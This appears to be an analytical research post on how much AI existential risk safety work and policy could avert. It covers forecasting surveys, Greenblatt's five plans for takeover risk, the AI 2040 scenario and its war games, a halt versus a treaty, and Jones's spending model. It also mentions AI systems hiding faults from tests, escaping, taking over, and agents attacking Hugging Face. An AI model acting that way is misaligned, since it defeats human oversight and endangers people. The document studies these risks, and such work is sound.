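The safeguards were hypothetical too. Screening of DNA orders was largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, although recent US administrations have moved towards stricter rules. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening in a letter covered by *Open Letter* (2026) in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. A campaign for the whole package therefore can't be credited with the full 0.85 points. If it raised the chance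 of adoption by 10 percentage points, it would avert a tenth of that, about 0.085 points a year, and only in a world where AI had the dangerous capability.

It would be a mistake to apply either the 68% or the 89% to Ord's 10%. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, since it would kill about one person in 80,000. Safeguards that stop most amateurs could do much less against a government weapons programme or an AI system pursuing its own plan, which are more plausible routes to an existential catastrophe. Screening DNA orders would do nothing to prevent a takeover that didn't use biology.

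### Why the risk given a policy is not the policy's effect

A forecaster who takes the question "What is the risk if this policy is adopted?" literally has to consider why governments would adopt it. Governments are more likely to adopt a strict policy when something has frightened them, so its adoption is some evidence that the technology is dangerous.

Suppose there are two possible scenarios. In the alarming one, AI systems cause serious accidents and resist control, and in the calm one they don't. Suppose also that a licensing law would halve the risk in both.

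| | Alarming | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk without the law | 40% | 5% |
| Risk with the law | 20% | 2.5% |

The law passes with a probability of 24%: 16 points from the alarming scenario and 8 from the calm one. So the risk, given that it passes, is

(16 × 20% + 8 × 2.5%) / 24 = 14.2%

It fails to pass with a probability of 76%, and only 4 of those points come from the alarming scenario. The risk, given that it doesn't pass, is

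(4 × 40% + 72 × 5%) / 76 = 6.8%

The law halves the risk, from 12% if governments passed it in neither scenario to 6% if they passed it in both. Comparing the 14.2% risk when the law passes with the 6.8% risk when it doesn't would wrongly suggest that the law doubles the risk. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | law) for the risk in worlds where the law happens to pass, and P(catastrophe | do(law)) for the risk if someone brought the law about and changed nothing else. Estimating the reducible share requires the second kind of probability.

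The bias can also make a useless policy look good. Suppose a law has no effect on risk, and the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If it is competent, the risk is 5% and the law has an 80% chance of passing. If it is incompetent, the risk is 25% and the law has a 20% chance of passing. The risk is then 9% where the law passes and 21% where it doesn't, so the law appears to remove 57% of the risk. The difference arises because competent governments are more likely to pass the law and are safer for other reasons.

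Parry and colleagues' survey includes a conditional forecast in which the condition could hardly have changed the risk itself. The researchers asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, against 5% of those without. The median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The trial would only have revealed a danger, so cancelling it would not have made anyone safer. FRI's cruxes from 2023 worked the same way, because participants said how much they would learn from an event, which may differ from how much the event would change the risk.

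The 2025 study of safeguards probably suffers less from this problem. FRI asked the experts to suppose that AI already had the dangerous capability, both with and without the safeguards, so the most obvious reason for alarm applied in both cases. Some confounding could remain, because a government that requires screening might do so only after an attack, or might be more careful in general. Researchers could reduce this confounding by telling respondents why the measure was adopted, or by asking them to hold everything else fixed. Two surveys about existential risk tried the second approach.

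### Two surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk, mostly at research organisations and OpenAI, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been. The first gave the cause as humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

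Bensinger defined "enough" research by asking respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible in which civilisation made a huge effort. He suggested imagining ten thousand computer emulations of top researchers' brains, with 200 years of subjective time to work on safety before advanced AI arrived. The emulations would somehow change nothing else about the world.

The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. The first answer approximates the achievable reduction in risk, since it is the chance of a drastic loss that enough research would have prevented. The second is a baseline for the risk from misaligned AI. Dividing the first by the second gives an avertable share of 67% using the medians or 75% using the means, but the respondents' comments show that the two questions are only loosely comparable.

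| First answer | Second answer | Ratio | Respondent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 200% | Massive technical research might also fix failures of coordination |
| 25% | 30% | 83% | A civilisation that did this much research would also be willing to sacrifice competitiveness |
| 15% | 30% | 50% | The people building AI might not follow the researchers' blueprint |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | Work on deployment matters and isn't technical research |
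| 20% | 90% | 22% | Technical research is necessary but far from sufficient |

A measure can't remove more than 100% of a risk. The ratio in the top row is 200% because that respondent's first answer included disasters, such as nuclear war, that fall outside the second. Other respondents disagreed about whether a solution that nobody applies counts as too little research. One respondent who answered 10% and 50% said that a narrower reading of the second question would reduce the 50% to about 15%, which would raise the ratio from 20% to 67%.

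The request to keep everything else the same didn't entirely work either. One respondent pointed out that a world with a tremendous technical effort would probably also put far more work into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to allow for that. The 83% in the table partly reflects such a world, because that respondent included the effect of the willingness to slow down that the research effort implied.

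Even a perfect ratio would describe the effect of two million researcher-years of work. It could serve as a rough ceiling on what technical research might achieve, but not as an estimate for any programme that someone could fund today. The sample is another reason for caution, because MIRI, which is known for its pessimism, employed 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer. Bensinger also thought that his views might have influenced people who knew them.

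The other survey offers a more realistic comparison. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The organisers asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, both in the actual world and in a counterfactual one where AI safety and governance got no further work or investment from people aligned with effective altruism, "rationality" (a related movement) or longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally). Respondents were to assume no other important changes, including in beliefs about the importance of AI risk. One of the organisers reported the results separately.

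| Probability of existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the work respondents expected | 10% | 23% |
| Without further work by those communities | 25% | 32% |
| Implied reduction | 15 points | 9 points |
| Implied share | 60% | 28% |

These questions come closer than Bensinger's to what the formula requires, because both probabilities are for the same outcome and respondents were asked about an effect. The means and medians still give very different shares. If the same people answered both questions, it is safer to subtract the means, because the difference between two means equals the average of the individual differences, which isn't generally true of medians. So 9 points is the better estimate of the average reduction these researchers expected, and 28% is the share to use with their mean baseline.

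The respondents were largely estimating the value of their own field, which they had chosen because they thought it mattered. They also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The 32% already includes the effect of whatever governments, companies and other scientists would do, so it is not an estimate of the risk if nobody made any effort.

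In their main question, Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to give the probability of each of several scenarios. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and the rest to war, deliberate misuse and other causes. On that view, a technique that made AI systems do exactly what their users wanted, and changed nothing else, could remove at most half of the risk.

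A commenter, Maxime Riche, tried to use the scenario probabilities to compare the value of whole fields of research. Clarke objected that the scenarios overlap and don't match up one to one with the fields. Better cooperation, for example, could prevent both a war and a reckless race to build unsafe AI. He thought comparing specific plans would be more useful. He is right that the survey can't rank fields, because you can't tell from a scenario's likelihood how easily anyone could prevent it.

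### What optimistic researchers expected in 2019

Two years before Bensinger's survey, AI Impacts interviewed several researchers about what would happen if people concerned with the long-term future did no extra work on AI. The interviewers had looked for relatively optimistic researchers (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*), so the answers indicate how an optimist might reason rather than what the field believed.

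Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no additional effort from longtermists. He expected AI to improve gradually and to fail in smaller ways first. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he also thought that developers would fix the underlying problems instead of patching the symptoms, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The remaining 10% is therefore the risk after a great deal of ordinary safety work. Longtermists could reduce this risk by at most 10 percentage points, but Shah didn't estimate the risk with their help, so the share they could remove can't be calculated from his figure.

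His 10% is well below the 25% median that Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave for a similar counterfactual a year later. He was considering a narrower outcome, and AI Impacts had picked him for his optimism. His estimate also depended on AI progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump, though he said he was very unsure what such a world would look like.

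Paul Christiano was the only one of the four to give both numbers. Shah, who summarised the interviews for his newsletter, reports Christiano's view that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10% and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%, averting half the loss. Christiano thought the effort could achieve so much partly because few people were working on the problem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he put the loss from failing to align AI at perhaps 10% or 20%. If the effort could still avert half the loss, it would be worth between 5% and 10% of the future's expected value.

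Readers of Shah's summary objected that it made this sound like a probability of catastrophe. The two can differ widely. Suppose half of the possible futures are sturdy, with a 90% chance of surviving every danger apart from AI, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that AI has a 5% chance of ruining a sturdy future and a 50% chance of ruining a fragile one. The probability of an AI catastrophe is then 27.5%. But AI reduces the expected value of the future by only 9.5%, because most of the fragile futures would have been lost to something else anyway.

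The reducible share also changes. A measure that eliminated AI risk in the fragile futures and had no effect in the sturdy ones would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 91%, from 27.5% to 2.5%, but the loss of expected value by 53%, from 9.5% to 4.5%. Christiano's half is a share of expected value, so multiplying it by a survey's probability of extinction would mix two quantities.

Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, put about a 10% chance on the problem being as hard as MIRI believed. This estimate of difficulty does not translate directly into a reducible share of risk, because extra work is unnecessary if the problem is easy and may be futile if it is nearly impossible. Gleave's case for the work, in AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019), is that a few more safety researchers could have a very large effect if they persuaded the rest of the field to pay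 more attention to safety.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that about a hundred people should follow the problem but that most early work would be wasted. He argued that safety research is far more effective once researchers have a concrete design to work on, so it would be better to save the money until then. He also expected advanced AI to take centuries. His argument implies that the same work could remove very different shares of the risk depending on when people do it, but none of these surveys included questions about timing. His case for waiting was reasonable in 2019, but researchers can now study powerful AI systems directly, so the same reasoning is now a case for spending the money.

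## Risk under different levels of effort

The value of safety research depends on when it happens and what everyone else is doing. A technique that takes three years to get right could remove much of the risk if governments hold AI development back for a decade, but none if two companies are racing a few weeks apart. One way to allow for this is to describe several worlds that differ in how hard people try to reduce the risk, and estimate the risk in each. The reducible share follows from the difference between any two estimates.

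The estimates are still judgements, but one person can make all of them for the same outcome, which avoids the mismatched questions that made Bensinger's ratios hard to interpret.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, describes five levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) and estimates how likely an AI takeover is at each. The title omits the fifth level, E, which is hardly a plan. The levels differ mainly in lead time, which is how long developers can spend on safety before someone less careful overtakes them.

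| Plan | Who makes the effort | What it provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead over its rivals, 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. Going from Plan E to Plan A would avert 68 percentage points, or 91% of the risk. The 75% is close to a no-effort baseline, though companies under Plan E would presumably still fix faults that annoyed their customers.

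The share of risk that could be averted, 91%, is less sensitive to errors than the absolute reduction of 68 percentage points. If Greenblatt's figure for Plan A is three times too low, the true risk under A is 21%, and the achievable reduction falls to 54 points, or 72% of the risk under Plan E. If his figure for Plan E is three times too high, the true risk under E is 25%, and the reduction falls to 18 points, again 72%. Someone who starts from an estimate like Rohin Shah's, a 10% chance of extinction with no extra work by longtermists, can't expect any plan to reduce risk by 68 points.

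Attributing the whole difference to cooperation also assumes that the worlds that reach Plan A are otherwise as dangerous as the rest. The same problem arose with the licensing law in the previous section.

Nobody knows which plan the world will follow, so an overall estimate has to average over all of them:

overall risk = P(A) × risk under A + P(B) × risk under B + … + P(E) × risk under E

The result is an expected-effort baseline with explicit assumptions about effort. For simplicity, suppose that only the two extremes, Plans A and E, are possible and that Plan E has a 90% chance of happening. The overall risk is then 0.90 × 75% + 0.10 × 7%, or 68.2%. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by 0.68 percentage points (68 basis points), to about 67.5%. The reduction would be the same whatever the starting probabilities were.

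People can also lower the overall risk by making one of the plans work better. If a plan has a 40% chance of happening, research that cuts the risk under it by 5 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 2 points. A campaign for Plan A would have to move about 3 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A to have the same effect.

This helps to explain Greenblatt's conclusion that people should mostly work on advancing Plans C and D, even though Plan A is so much safer than E. He also thinks that the staff and leaders of AI companies have an especially important role. If, for illustration, each of the four steps from E up to A removed 17 percentage points of risk, a campaign to move the world from E to D would have to shift four times as much probability as a campaign to move it from E to A to avert the same amount of risk. That may well be easier, because persuading a company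 to give a small safety team some computing power is a much smaller request than persuading rival governments to hold back for ten years.

### A plan with a date

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo (one of Carlsmith's reviewers), published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world does something like Greenblatt's Plan A. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt is one of its six named authors, so its estimates are not an independent check on his.

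Kokotajlo discusses the odds in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded at the end of July. He describes five options that an American president might have around 2028, with letters that partly overlap with Greenblatt's:

- **Plan D** is the default. AI companies race each other and China as fast as they can.
- **Plan C** adds regulation, but only enough to slow the United States by a few months, so that it stays ahead.
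- **Plan B** is Plan C plus an attempt to hold China back, possibly by sabotage.
- **Plan S** shuts down the development of new AI systems.
- **Plan A** is the deal with China.

Kokotajlo's Plan D sounds more like Greenblatt's Plan E than Greenblatt's Plan D, and Greenblatt's five plans don't include a shutdown. Only the two Plan As are similar enough to compare.

| Level of effort | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo |
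|---|---|---|
| Low | 75%, AI takeover under Plan E | More than 50%, loss of control under current conditions |
| Plan A | 7%, AI takeover | About 15%, "total catastrophe" |

Kokotajlo says his co-authors have different estimates from his 15%. His figure probably covers more than takeover, because he also worries about a world war and about a few people using AI to seize power. If losing control of AI counts as a total catastrophe, the risk of one under current conditions must be above 50%, and Plan A would remove at least 70% of that risk. This is compatible with Greenblatt's 91%, since a measure aimed partly at takeover should remove a smaller share of a broader risk.

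Both men think more time would help a great deal. One reason, according to Kokotajlo, is that developers can't rely on testing to find every problem, because AI systems smart enough to understand their situation could hide their faults until it is too late. Another is that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their work, and these delays add up. He thinks three months is hopelessly short and even ten years would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful about ten years in which trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability do most of it.

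*AI 2040* gives its Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. So even if Plan A would remove 91% of the risk, the expected reduction is only about 5–18% of the risk. As with the treaty in the first section, an overall estimate of AI risk from the same source would already include that reduction.

Timing is one reason for the low odds. The deal in the scenario begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks it is as likely as not that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happened first, negotiators would be trying to stop something already under way. Partly for this reason, he now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, then inviting China to do the same. He also considers each of the scenario's main elements unlikely on its own: a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by the companies, and the publication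 of all their research.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different political problem. The scenario assumes that by 2028 American leaders will think about AI much as safety researchers do, including by seeing AI policy and relations with China as a single issue. The reader expects most politicians to treat them as separate. The reader also says the scenario never considers that a government alarmed enough to negotiate with China might also take over the AI companies. It is hard to say how far this should lower the 5–20%, because Kokotajlo thinks people in Washington know what is feasible now but not what will be feasible in a few years, once AI has changed the situation.

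The group has also run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, with players free to do whatever they thought realistic. The players usually raced, and by the end the AI systems were typically powerful enough to take over if they wanted to. About ten other games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

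The share of these games that end in AI takeover is not a reliable estimate of the real risk, because the person playing the AI systems often decides the most important fact, whether those systems are aligned. The games are more informative about what goes wrong politically. In about two of the Plan A games, the countries cut the computing power available for AI without making much progress on safety. A new American administration then removed the limits, development sped up again, and AI took over. In another game, researchers had solved the alignment problem, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with the Chinese leader.

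The games also suggest that political will may come too late. In a fair number of the games that started from a race, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a powerful system had escaped. Such a world makes an enormous effort and still gets little of the benefit, so forecasters need to estimate when the world will reach a given level of effort as well as whether it will.

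### Whether anything short of a halt would be enough

Researchers at MIRI think that even Plan A would leave most of the risk in place. They expect the present course to end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, and want governments to prepare for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Kokotajlo, who has talked with them a fair amount, describes their objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. Plan A depends on building AI systems that are about as capable as the best human experts and that honestly help people solve the remaining problems. MIRI researchers doubt that the world would get that far, because they expect the people in charge to approve systems that seem aligned but aren't.

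Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks that if Plan A fails, the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first few years. But he disagrees about how likely that is. He expects people to succeed if they have enough time and the deal is well run, though he does not expect the world to allow enough time.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader, who admitted to having only skimmed it, gave numbers for a view close to MIRI's. The reader put the chance of extinction or a loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have been, and thought regulation that allowed the research to continue would hardly lower it. If somebody discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and it became public, the reader thought extinction would be almost certain. If only the American and Chinese governments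 had it, the reader put the chance of extinction within three years at 95%. For someone with these beliefs, only stopping the research would reduce the risk much, and milder measures would lower it by a few percentage points at best.

Another reader in the discussion thought *AI 2040* relied too much on regulators. In the scenario, governments slow down improvements in AI training methods. The reader imagined an understaffed American agency trying to judge a subtle advance in an Indian company's model while also handling complaints about bias and environmental harm, and rivals copying the advance before anyone acted. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and preferred to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. If the agreement later collapsed, countries would need perhaps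 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading systems again. One of the scenario's authors replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but wasn't sure. An author also told the first reader that a halt might be the better plan.

Their main reason for preferring Plan A is that they don't expect a halt to last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before expiring in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give secret projects time to catch up. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to build something decisive with them. Chips and training methods would also keep improving, until a university could train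 a dangerous system and no treaty could be enforced. So the authors want to get what they can from an agreement within a decade or two. Kokotajlo says he might support a halt instead if convinced that such deals could stay stable for decades.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a halt removes all the risk while it holds, and that if it breaks down, the risk is the same 75% as under Greenblatt's Plan E. A halt then leaves less risk than Plan A's 7% only if its chance of breaking down is below about 9% (7 divided by 75). With Kokotajlo's rougher figures of 15% and 50% in place of 7% and 75%, that threshold rises to 30%. Someone closer to MIRI's view might put the risk at 95% by default and 85% under Plan A (both figures are invented). For them, a halt is better unless its chance of breaking down is about 90% or more.

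So the two camps could agree about how fragile treaties are and still recommend different plans. The calculation slightly understates the case for a halt, because it assumes that people learn nothing useful during it. It may also understate the case for Plan A, since Greenblatt's 7% presumably already allows for some chance that the deal collapses.

Paul Christiano is much more hopeful about milder measures. He argued in 2023 that AI companies could reduce the risk dramatically by adopting good "responsible scaling policies", which are commitments to test for dangerous abilities as systems improve and to pause if the company's protections are not good enough. He thought even very good company policies would leave some risk, and that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce it further. But he expected such policies to provide most of the benefit, to be much easier politically, and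 to make effective regulation more likely.

In terms of Greenblatt's levels, Christiano's view implies that most of the reducible risk is gone once companies behave well and governments hold them to it, while MIRI's view implies that almost all of it remains. A campaign for better company policies would therefore be among the best available projects if Christiano is right and close to worthless if MIRI is right. It might even do harm if the policies reassured people who would otherwise have demanded a halt. Christiano's argument also depends on the policies being good and on companies following them, and by 2026 there was some evidence about that.

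### How much effort the world was making in 2026

The events of 2026 fit best somewhere between Greenblatt's Plans D and C, with a few early signs of something more ambitious.

Under Plan C, the leading company would use a lead of two to nine months to make its systems safe. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI gave up training time in both cases, so the pauses are better evidence of effort than a public statement. However, the company made them in response to failures, and the August pause was much shorter than Plan C's two-month minimum. A pause also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is using the time to solve the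 problems that worry Greenblatt.

Anthropic, meanwhile, weakened its formal commitment. Its scaling policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with the reasoning behind Plan C, since a company without a lead has no time to spare. But it also means that if two companies are level, neither has promised to stop. The kind of policy Christiano had placed his hopes on now depended on the state of the race. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, which would avoid that problem if his competitors or the government acted on his call.

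Plan B requires the US government to secure one to three years for safety work, and the government had not done so by early October. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court, and provides no lead time. Trump had also said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". On October 4, Gizmodo reported, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment shows that the White House takes the subject seriously, but not that it is willing to slow development.

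Kokotajlo sees better evidence in the administration's actions earlier in the year. After opposing nearly every kind of AI regulation, it abruptly restricted access to Anthropic's Claude models over fears that people could get round their safeguards. He finds this encouraging because it shows that a government can reverse its position quickly once it is frightened. The reversal is also a reason to put a wide range around any estimate of the probability of Plan A or B, since this year's policy may be a poor guide to policy two years from now.

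There has also been some movement towards Plan A. Axios reported in September that, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel is far short of a deal in which each country inspects the other's data centres, but this sort of contact might lead to one.

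*AI 2040* gave its 5–20% estimate before any of this happened, so the estimate might now be higher, unless it already allowed for talks of this kind. Suppose the dialogue raised the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12%, with the extra 2 points coming entirely from Plan E. By Greenblatt's figures, that would have removed about 1.4 percentage points of takeover risk. If the 2 points came from Plan B or C instead, the gain would be smaller, because those plans already include some of the effort.

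## How total spending reduces risk in Charles Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures effort in money, whereas Greenblatt and Kokotajlo measure it mainly by how much time it leaves for safety work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he combines the baseline risk and the reducible share in one equation to calculate how much a society should spend. His central estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, although his calculation seems to leave out most of the cost.

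### The risk equation

Jones writes the probability of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

- δ0 is the no-effort baseline, the risk if nobody spends anything.
- φ is the reducible share, here the fraction of δ0 that unlimited spending would remove.
- x is what each person spends and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending.
- α is how effective the spending is.

The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the reducible risk, which shrinks towards zero as spending grows.

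Since α is hard to judge directly, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the reducible risk would disappear if people spent one entire year's GDP on the problem. If people have T years before the danger arrives and spend a share x of GDP in each year, then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

Jones's central case assumes that δ0 is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years, which makes αN about 6.93. Half of the 1% risk is reducible, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that reducible part, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%.

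### What a life is worth

To compare the risk with spending, Jones uses the *value of a statistical life*, the amount that a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate this value. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or look at behaviour, such as how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous jobs.

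Jones values a life at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use for safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year, if the money removes the whole risk. Jones compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

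In the model, $10 million equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left to live but will have only 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years, so Jones reduces the 180 by a quarter. Discounting the future at 1% a year lowers the figure further, to about 120 years. The central case gives no weight to future generations.

### The central case and its variations

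People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much as the risk it removes is worth. In the central case, the benefit of the first dollar, divided by its cost, is

αN × φδ0 × 120 = 6.93 × 0.005 × 120 = 4.2

As spending grows, less reducible risk is left, so each additional dollar removes less of it. People also have less to live on, so each additional dollar is harder to give up. When spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, the benefit of another dollar has fallen from 4.2 to 1.4 and its cost has risen from 1 to 1.4, so people should spend no more than that.

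That removes two thirds of the reducible risk, but only a third of the total, leaving a residual risk of 0.67%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion a year. Jones also varies one input at a time:

| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Reducible risk removed | Total risk removed | Residual risk |
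|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 15.8 | 67% | 33% | 0.67% |
| Less is reducible (φ = 0.2) | 5.9 | 33% | 7% | 0.93% |
| More is reducible (φ = 0.8) | 20.8 | 76% | 61% | 0.39% |
| Half the baseline (δ0 = 0.5%) | 8.3 | 44% | 22% | 0.39% |
| Twice the baseline (δ0 = 2%) | 23.2 | 80% | 40% | 1.20% |
| Less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 15% | 7% | 0.93% |
| More effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 87% | 43% | 0.57% |

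The third and fourth cases have the same residual risk, but the spending averts 61 basis points of risk in one and 11 in the other. Residual risk alone is therefore a poor measure of what the spending achieved.

The best amount of spending depends on δ0 and φ only through their product, the reducible risk. Halving φ would therefore reduce spending to 8.3% of GDP, as halving δ0 does. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and a quarter of it is reducible could agree on the budget with someone who thinks the risk is 1% and half of it is reducible.

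More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. As ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the best amount to spend doubles, because spending reduces risk more. At 0.8 it falls again, because less money is enough. So a large recommended budget is not evidence that spending would avert a lot of risk.

When Jones also counts one future generation as large as today's population, and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

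### When the best amount is nothing

If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either, since later ones remove less risk and cost more. So people should spend nothing when

αN × φδ0 × value of life < 1

where the value of life is the 120 from above. In the central case, the left side is 4.2. Jones uses a simpler approximation, which gives 3, and notes that cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its central value would bring the result below 1. So would a baseline of 0.1%.

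With Jones's other central inputs, the exact formula gives optimal spending of zero whenever the reducible risk is below about 0.12 percentage points. This would be the case if the baseline risk were 1% and only a tenth of it were reducible, which is 0.1 points. Optimal spending rises quickly above that threshold, reaching 5.9% of GDP when the reducible risk is 0.2 points.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range in which all values were equally likely: 0–2% for δ0, 0–1 for φ, 0–0.99 for ξ, 5–20 years for T and $5–15 million for the value of a life.

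| Simulations | Average spending, % of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central ranges | 8.1 | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4 | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Baseline risk of 0–10% | 20.7 | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The optimal budget is small in very few runs. In the first row, only 1.8% of runs put it between zero and 1% of GDP. The average of 8.1% is about half of the central 15.8%, although the inputs average close to their central values. This is partly because very ineffective spending isn't worth paying for and very effective spending reduces the risk with less money.

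The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose and falls to 12.8% with a wider range for baseline risk, so it is not an estimate of the chance that safety spending is futile.

These figures come from the March 2025 version. The central results appeared in Jones's January 2025 draft, and his August 2025 slides repeat the simulation results exactly. The published chapter, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, keeps the main claim that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones now places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. According to Gilson, he was still quoting an average of slightly over 8% and no spending in about a third of runs in January 2026.

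### The missing cost

The central case fails a simple check, because people would be paying more than twice what removing all the reducible risk is worth to them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, while Jones values removing all the reducible risk at 60% of one year's GDP. The spending also removes only two thirds of that risk.

The problem seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but apparently only one year of lost consumption when he calculates what the spending costs. Counting all ten years of cost lowers the first dollar's return from 4.2 to 0.42, so the best amount to spend in the central case would be zero.

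The result is the same in dollars. One basis point of extinction risk equals about 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. Averting them is worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. In the central case, averting the first basis point would cost the United States about $900 billion.

This correction is derived from Jones's equations, but he does not make it himself. His rough figure of 5% of GDP a year avoids the problem because he spreads the value of removing the risk over twenty years, but he assumes that the spending removes all of the risk. The simulations use the same equations as the central case, so if the full cost were counted, optimal spending would be zero in most of the runs in the first row.

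Large budgets could still be justified if the risk is higher or the spending works better than Jones assumes. His published figure of 15.8% would be correct if the baseline risk over the decade were 10% instead of 1%, with a residual risk of 6.7%. His central ξ assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk. On that assumption, some spending is worthwhile once the reducible risk exceeds about 1.2 percentage points. At his 1% baseline, a year's GDP would have to remove more than about 80% of the reducible risk for any spending to be worthwhile.

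### Where the inputs come from

Jones cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had medians of 5% or 10%, but chooses a baseline of 1%. He calls this relatively conservative, but his baseline covers ten years and the survey's horizon was much longer. Its hundred-year question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, or about 0.5% and 1.5% per decade if the risk were spread evenly. It probably isn't, because the risk in Jones's ten years depends heavily on whether very powerful AI arrives in that time.

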